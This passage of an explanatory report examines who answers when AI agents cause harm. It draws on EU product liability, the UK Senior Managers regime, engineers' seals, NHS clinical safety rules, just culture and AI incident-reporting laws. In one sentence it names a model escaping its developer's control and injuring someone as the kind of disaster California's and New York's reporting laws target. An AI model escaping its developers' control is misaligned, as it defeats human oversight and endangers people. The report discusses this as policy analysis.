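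A small caterer may also end up paying for a decision that a much larger company made. The parents already know the caterer's name, and their claim against it is the easiest to prove. The Directive forbids contracts that limit what a business owes the injured person, but it leaves claims between businesses mostly to national law. A large software company may therefore be able to limit what customers recover from it, and a small caterer has little power to negotiate. Reed Smith advises companies to review which of their contracts settle who reimburses whom. It is fair for the caterer to pay something, since it chose to use the agent and can switch to a safer one. But if it can't recover the rest, it bears the loss from the larger company's decision, which is a financial version of the moral crumple zone.

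Model developers are the most likely to escape liability. Rossini (2026) argues in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* that essential gaps in liability remain, especially for them. In the school-lunch case, the developer could say that the product maker's design caused the defect. If the developer had released its model as free and open-source software outside any commercial activity, the Directive would not apply to it. A company that builds such a model into a commercial product is liable for the model's defects, so the parents could still receive compensation. But the developer, who could correct the fault in every product that uses the model, would have no financial reason to do so.

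## Ways for organisations to keep someone answerable

If the pupil's parents want an explanation as well as compensation, they or an inspector must be able to question a specific person. Bovens (2006), in *Analysing and Assessing Public Accountability*, describes four ways to choose that person when many people contributed. He describes an interplay of "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions" in government bodies, where officials inherit old habits, add their own ideas and often leave before anyone sees the results.

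### Four ways to choose who answers

*Corporate accountability* treats the organisation as a single actor, so the catering company itself is answerable for the harm. Courts and regulators often prefer this because they don't have to work out which employee did what. But for the same reason, the company can pay a fine without anyone inside it explaining their part in the harm.

Under *hierarchical accountability*, the person at the top answers to outsiders and then questions her own subordinates, who question theirs. The caterer's new managing director would answer to the inspector, but her explanation can only be as good as what her managers tell her. NASA's head of space flight, for example, could not have explained an objection that nobody had reported to him.

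*Collective accountability* lets outsiders hold any member answerable for everything the organisation did. This is quick but usually unfair. Bovens gives the example of fraud at the EU's statistics office, where a statistician who only processed data would be as answerable as a director who ordered secret accounts. He thinks this approach suits only special cases, such as small bodies whose members decide together.

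With *individual accountability*, each person answers for their own part, as doctors do before a disciplinary tribunal. In *The Quest for Responsibility*, Bovens prefers this approach, although outsiders may struggle to apply it. His condition is that individuals must have the chance to behave responsibly. The dietitian had little chance to do so, because her screen hid the error.

An organisation can make it easier to hold individuals accountable by deciding beforehand who will answer for what. Some industries do this, and others have found ways to question people without threatening them.

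| Arrangement | Who answers | To whom | What can happen to them |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Senior Managers regime | A named executive | Financial regulators | A fine, a ban or a lost bonus |
| Engineer's seal | The engineer who sealed the drawings | A state licensing board | Loss of the licence to practise |
| NHS software safety rules | The manufacturer and the hospital, each with a clinical safety officer | Mostly each other | The hospital should not buy or use the product |
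| Air-accident investigation | Anyone with relevant evidence | Independent investigators | No penalty from the investigators |
| Just culture | An employee who made a mistake | The employer | Support, coaching or discipline |

### Bank executives with named responsibilities

After the 2008 financial crisis, a British parliamentary commission complained that senior bankers had avoided accountability by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. In its words, "a buck that does not stop with an individual stops nowhere". Parliament responded with the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which began with banks in 2016 and now covers most financial firms. Two regulators run it. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) checks that banks and insurers are financially sound, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises how firms treat their customers.

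According to the PRA's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020), each senior manager needs a regulator's approval and must have a written statement of their responsibilities. The firm also keeps a map showing who manages what, and must make someone responsible for certain areas, such as outsourcing. Senior managers may delegate work, but they must take "reasonable steps" to keep their area under control. A manager who took such steps has a defence if something still goes wrong.

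TSB, a British bank, moved its customers' data to a new computer platform in April 2018. The data arrived safely, but the platform failed at once, disrupting all of the bank's branches and its online and telephone services. Some problems lasted until December, and TSB paid customers £32.7 million in redress. Carlos Abarca, the bank's chief information officer, had assured the board that the supplier preparing the platform was ready, but he had not made sure that TSB had enough evidence of this. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) fined him £81,620, and the PRA and the Financial Conduct Authority together fined the bank £48.65 million.

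A company that deploys an AI agent depends on its suppliers in much the same way. The PRA fined Abarca, who had not built the faulty platform, for passing on an assurance that he should have checked. Unlike the branch staff who faced angry customers, he was senior enough to demand more evidence or tell the board to wait.

It is harder to show that the regime has made executives behave better. In a PRA survey, 94% of senior managers and 96% of firms said the regime had improved behaviour in the industry. But the PRA itself urges caution because these firms were answering their own regulator, and Reid's *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR* notes that the survey reached under 10% of the firms the PRA regulates. The independent Banking Standards Board asked bank employees whether their leaders took responsibility, especially when things went wrong, and the share who agreed rose from 58% in 2016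 to 66% in 2019. Employees had less reason to flatter the regulator, but the survey had no comparison group of banks outside the regime, and it covered a wider range of staff over time.

Penalties are rare. The FCA opened 64 investigations in the regime's first seven years, and only one had led to enforcement action, according to IFA Magazine's *Just one senior manager punished in seven years under SMCR*. When the PRA later fined the former head of Wyelands Bank, JD Supra's *Former chief executive of bank fined* counted it as only the third successful case against a senior manager for breaking the regime's conduct rules. This could mean executives are behaving well or regulators seldom pursue them. Firms also seldom report disciplining their own executives. In about four and a half years, the PRA received 16 notices of disciplinary action against senior managers, who held some 7,850 positions.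 People interviewed for *The Senior Managers and Certification Regime in UK practice and global context*, eight years after the regime began, thought that firms had worked extremely hard on it at first but that regulators' attention had since moved elsewhere.

The UK government now wants a lighter version of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime. In July 2026 a bill to remove its more prescriptive requirements was before the House of Lords, according to Simmons & Simmons' *SMCR+ View* (2026). The PRA's *Review of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SM&CR)* (2026) gave firms more time to replace an executive who leaves unexpectedly, but it also applied the senior managers' conduct rules to whoever fills in. The second change is worth copying for AI agents, since a company can easily forget to reassign an agent when the person responsible for it leaves.

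### The engineer's seal

In the United States, a licensed engineer must usually sign and seal the structural drawings for a public building. The seal certifies that she prepared the design or supervised the people who did. State rules generally forbid her to seal work she did not control.

In 1981 two walkways collapsed in a Kansas City hotel and killed 114 people. The steel fabricator had proposed hanging the walkways from pairs of shorter rods instead of single long ones, which roughly doubled the load on the upper walkway's connections. The engineering firm approved this change without calculating its effect. Its engineers later argued that, by custom, the fabricator was supposed to design the connections. Missouri still revoked the licences of the project engineer and his superior, who had sealed the drawings, and an appeal court upheld the decision in 1988.

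The engineers and the fabricator had each relied on the other, as the lawyers in *Lacey* did. The seal didn't prevent this, but it established afterwards who had been responsible for checking. Sealing a design also requires more than the dietitian's approval did, because the engineer must have supervised the design work, not just reviewed the result. By that standard, nobody could properly seal 240 changes a day from a team of coding agents.

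It is hard to test whether engineers' seals prevent accidents, because nearly every comparable building has one. Many states also let engineers design products for their own employer without a licence, and people who build AI agents don't need one at all.

### Safety officers at both companies

England's National Health Service (NHS) requires both the companies that make health software and the organisations that use it to assess its risks to patients. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* explains that a manufacturer must assess its product and have a clinical safety officer throughout development. Each hospital must then assess the product again in its own setting. Clinical safety officers, who are clinicians trained in digital safety, carry out both assessments. A hospital must not buy a product that lacks the manufacturer's assessment,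 or use one without doing its own.

A similar rule might have helped the dietitian. The caterer's safety officer would have had to ask how the agent handled a change of supplier, and someone at the product maker would have had the job of answering.

However, hospitals often don't follow the rules. Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards*, used freedom of information requests to ask 239 NHS organisations about their software. In the replies that covered safety assessments, only 17% of the tools in use had both assessments on record, and 70% had neither. Just 13 organisations said all their tools had both. If one of these tools injures somebody, the hospital may be unable to show that anyone considered the risk. The study didn't measure harm to patients, and a missing document doesn't prove a tool is dangerous.

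One reason is that no central body monitors compliance. In Bovens's terms, the rules create a duty to explain but no forum that regularly asks for an explanation. Safety officers also lack support. In a 2024 survey described in Digital Health's *Digital clinical safety in the UK*, they raised concerns about limited capacity and a lack of backing from senior leaders. Some manufacturers are also unhelpful. They must "make available" their safety reports, but according to Safehand's *Review of the DCB 0129 0160 standards part 1* (2025), hospitals sometimes have to work hard to find out about a new release and get its report. NHS England is now reviewing both standards.

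### Finding out what happened without punishing people

Air-accident investigators give up the power to punish so that people will tell them more. Under international rules, they work only to prevent future accidents, as the NTSB did in Tempe. They can recommend changes but usually can't order anyone to make them. Flying has become much safer under this system, though better aircraft and training also contributed.

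There is clearer evidence that protecting people makes them report more. In 2001 Denmark passed a law to protect aviation staff who reported mistakes confidentially. Its air traffic controllers had filed about 15 reports in the previous year and filed more than 900 in the first year of the new system. Most such incidents had presumably gone unreported before. These figures don't show how many accidents the reports prevented.

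Many hospitals and airlines limit this protection through a policy called "just culture". In the version that the safety consultant David Marx popularised, an employer separates three kinds of conduct:

- **Error:** A nurse misreads a label. Her employer supports her and changes the label.
- **Risk-taking:** She skips a barcode check because everyone on the ward does and it seems harmless. Her employer coaches her and finds out why people skip the check.
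- **Recklessness:** She knowingly ignores a serious danger without good reason. Her employer disciplines her.

The Therac-25 operator who pressed "P" was at most taking a risk, given what she had learned in training. Employers usually apply these categories to front-line staff, but the categories fit managers too. The caterer's operations manager, who put off acting on a warning, took a risk with other people's health and perhaps acted recklessly.

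A just culture policy is easier to adopt than to practise. Many American hospitals have one, but in a 2018 national survey, fewer than half of the answers were favourable when hospital staff were asked whether mistakes were held against them.

One objection to inquiries of this kind is that they let wrongdoers escape punishment. A manager could admit to investigators that he ignored a warning, help them write a good report, and keep his job. The victim's family might reasonably feel that the inquiry had protected the wrong person.

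But the protection covers only what people tell the investigators. Police and regulators can still collect their own evidence of what those people did. Prosecutors charged Rafaela Vasquez over the crash in Tempe although the federal investigators assigned no blame, and Air France and Airbus both stood trial for manslaughter over Flight 447. Without the protection, the manager might have said nothing, leaving the family with neither a punishment nor an explanation.

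This reply works only if someone holds the second inquiry and looks beyond the operator. In Tempe, prosecutors charged only the driver, and the Therac-25 overdoses led to no official inquiry. A company that promises not to punish honest mistakes should therefore have a separate process for recklessness, and the managers whose decisions are in question should not run it.

### Naming a person for an AI agent's decisions

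In a 2025 survey by MIT Sloan Management Review and the consulting firm BCG, 10% of organisations said they had handed decision-making powers to AI, and respondents expected the share to reach 35% within three years, according to BCG's *What happens when AI stops asking permission* (2025). In September 2026, a panel convened by MIT Sloan Management Review and BCG advised companies to name a human for every decision and to govern the system as a whole.

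These two pieces of advice can conflict. Suppose the building firm's payment agent handles 400 invoices a day, and a person needs three minutes to check one properly. That is 20 hours of checking a day, so the firm would have to hire three people or let staff put their names to invoices they haven't properly checked. But if the firm only governs the system as a whole, perhaps through a committee, nobody in particular has to explain why £40,000 went to a fraudster.

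The Senior Managers regime suggests a way to reconcile them. Every important activity at a bank falls within some executive's area, but the executive isn't expected to approve every transaction. The building firm could likewise make its finance manager answerable for all routine payments, because she decides what the agent may do alone, and still require individual approval for large or unusual ones. A named person would then be answerable for every decision, usually the person who set the rules.

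Some failures will still fall between two people's areas. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard points out that a single use of AI can involve several senior managers' duties. If the finance manager controls the agent and the head of IT controls the supplier database, each may think the other is watching for changed bank details. The company needs one person to answer for how the parts work together. BCG warns that companies tend to give a successful agent more autonomy without a full review, so that person should also approve any new powers for the agent.

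Britain's financial regulators are trying to fit AI into the existing regime. The FCA's Mills Review of AI in retail finance, published in July 2026, found that no respondent wanted to change how the regime assigns accountability, according to Skadden's *FCA's Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services* (2026). The review describes the regime as robust where AI supports people's decisions. According to TLT's *FCA publishes landmark Mills Review into AI and retail financial services*, it identifies more strain where firms delegate more to AI and understand less of how it works. It calls for firms to monitor results continuously instead of relying on a single test before launch. Anthropic's vending-machine experiments suggest that continuous monitoring makes sense for agents.

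In November 2026 the FCA reminded firms that use AI agents that their obligations stay with the business and its senior managers, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026). This makes clear who is answerable, but executives also need to know which steps count as reasonable. The FCA had published examples of good and poor practice in October, but David Rundle, a lawyer, complained in Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026) that they did little to clarify what the regulator expects. Executives who can't tell what would protect them may produce a lot of paperwork in the hope that some of it will, which does very little for customers.

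Singapore's January 2026 guidance on agents also combines controls on the system with named people who are answerable for it. Under the guidance, organisations should limit in advance what an agent can reach and do, and choose checkpoints where it must ask a person for approval, such as before an irreversible action. They should also check whether the people giving approval remain effective. But the guidance is voluntary, so a company that ignores it may never have to explain why.

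The EU's AI Act will require organisations that deploy a high-risk system to assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The provider will have to design the system so that those people can understand its limits, override it and stop it. These duties go further than requiring a named overseer, because both companies must also equip that person to oversee the system. The EU has postponed these and other high-risk duties, so no company has to follow them yet.

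### Reporting serious incidents to the state

Two US state laws require AI developers to report serious incidents to the state, whether or not a victim complains. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will give large developers 72 hours.

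Such reports could bring together warnings that might otherwise stay scattered, as they did among the Therac-25 hospitals. California also protects employees who work on these risks if they report a serious danger, and it lets members of the public report incidents. However, the state keeps individual reports confidential and publishes only anonymous summaries, so a victim might never learn that a report exists.

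The laws are meant for disasters, such as a model that escapes its developer's control and injures someone. A wrong allergen entry would almost certainly not qualify, even if it put a child in hospital. The caterer and the product maker would have no duty to report under either law, because they don't develop advanced models. For everyday harms, companies need to exchange reports through their contracts, an industry group or a regulator for their sector.

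### What keeps a named person from becoming a scapegoat

A company can name the responsible person in advance and still treat them unfairly. Uber had told Vasquez that watching the road was her job, which made it easy to blame her alone. If a caterer made its most junior planner the official "owner" of the menu agent and changed nothing else, she would be a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for failures she had little power to prevent.

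Abarca's position at TSB differed mainly because he had real power over the decision. A named person must be able to stop the agent without having to persuade anyone else. Fritz Hager could take the Therac-25 at Tyler out of service himself, whereas Allan McDonald could only ask NASA's managers to delay the Challenger launch.

Stopping an agent may cost the company money, so the person also needs to be fairly senior. Seniority isn't always enough. Robert Lund was a vice-president at Thiokol and still gave way to his boss. The named person should be able to go directly to the board, or to a regulator, if a superior overrules her. A senior person is also more likely to have helped choose the agent's permissions and the number of people who check its work, which makes it fairer to question her about them.

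She can't use this power well if she learns about problems only after an accident. She needs to see the agent's logs, customers' complaints and reports of near misses from every site. At the caterer, the warning about copied allergen entries should have gone to her automatically. Records also protect her, because they can show when she asked for a change and who refused it.

The named person also needs staff and time. Thiokol's O-ring team complained of too little help, much as the NHS safety officers do. If the named person asks for another reviewer and her manager refuses, he should record his reasons and answer for what that reviewer would probably have caught.

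People who report problems need protection from their employer, as McDonald did after he testified. A company's promise not to retaliate is more reliable if an outside body can enforce it, because the report may embarrass the managers who made the promise.

Finally, she needs a counterpart at the developer or product maker. Hager could reproduce the Therac-25 fault, but only AECL could correct the software. A contract for an AI agent could name an engineer who must answer safety questions within a few days and tell every customer when any customer reports a serious error. A large bank can insist on such a term, but a small caterer probably can't. A regulator may therefore have to require it, as the NHS does for health software, and then check that the engineer replies.

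These powers also leave the named person with fewer excuses. If she could have stopped the agent, had read the warnings and had enough staff, it is fair to blame her for doing nothing. A company that wants to hold her to that standard should let her refuse the role until she has what she needs to do it.
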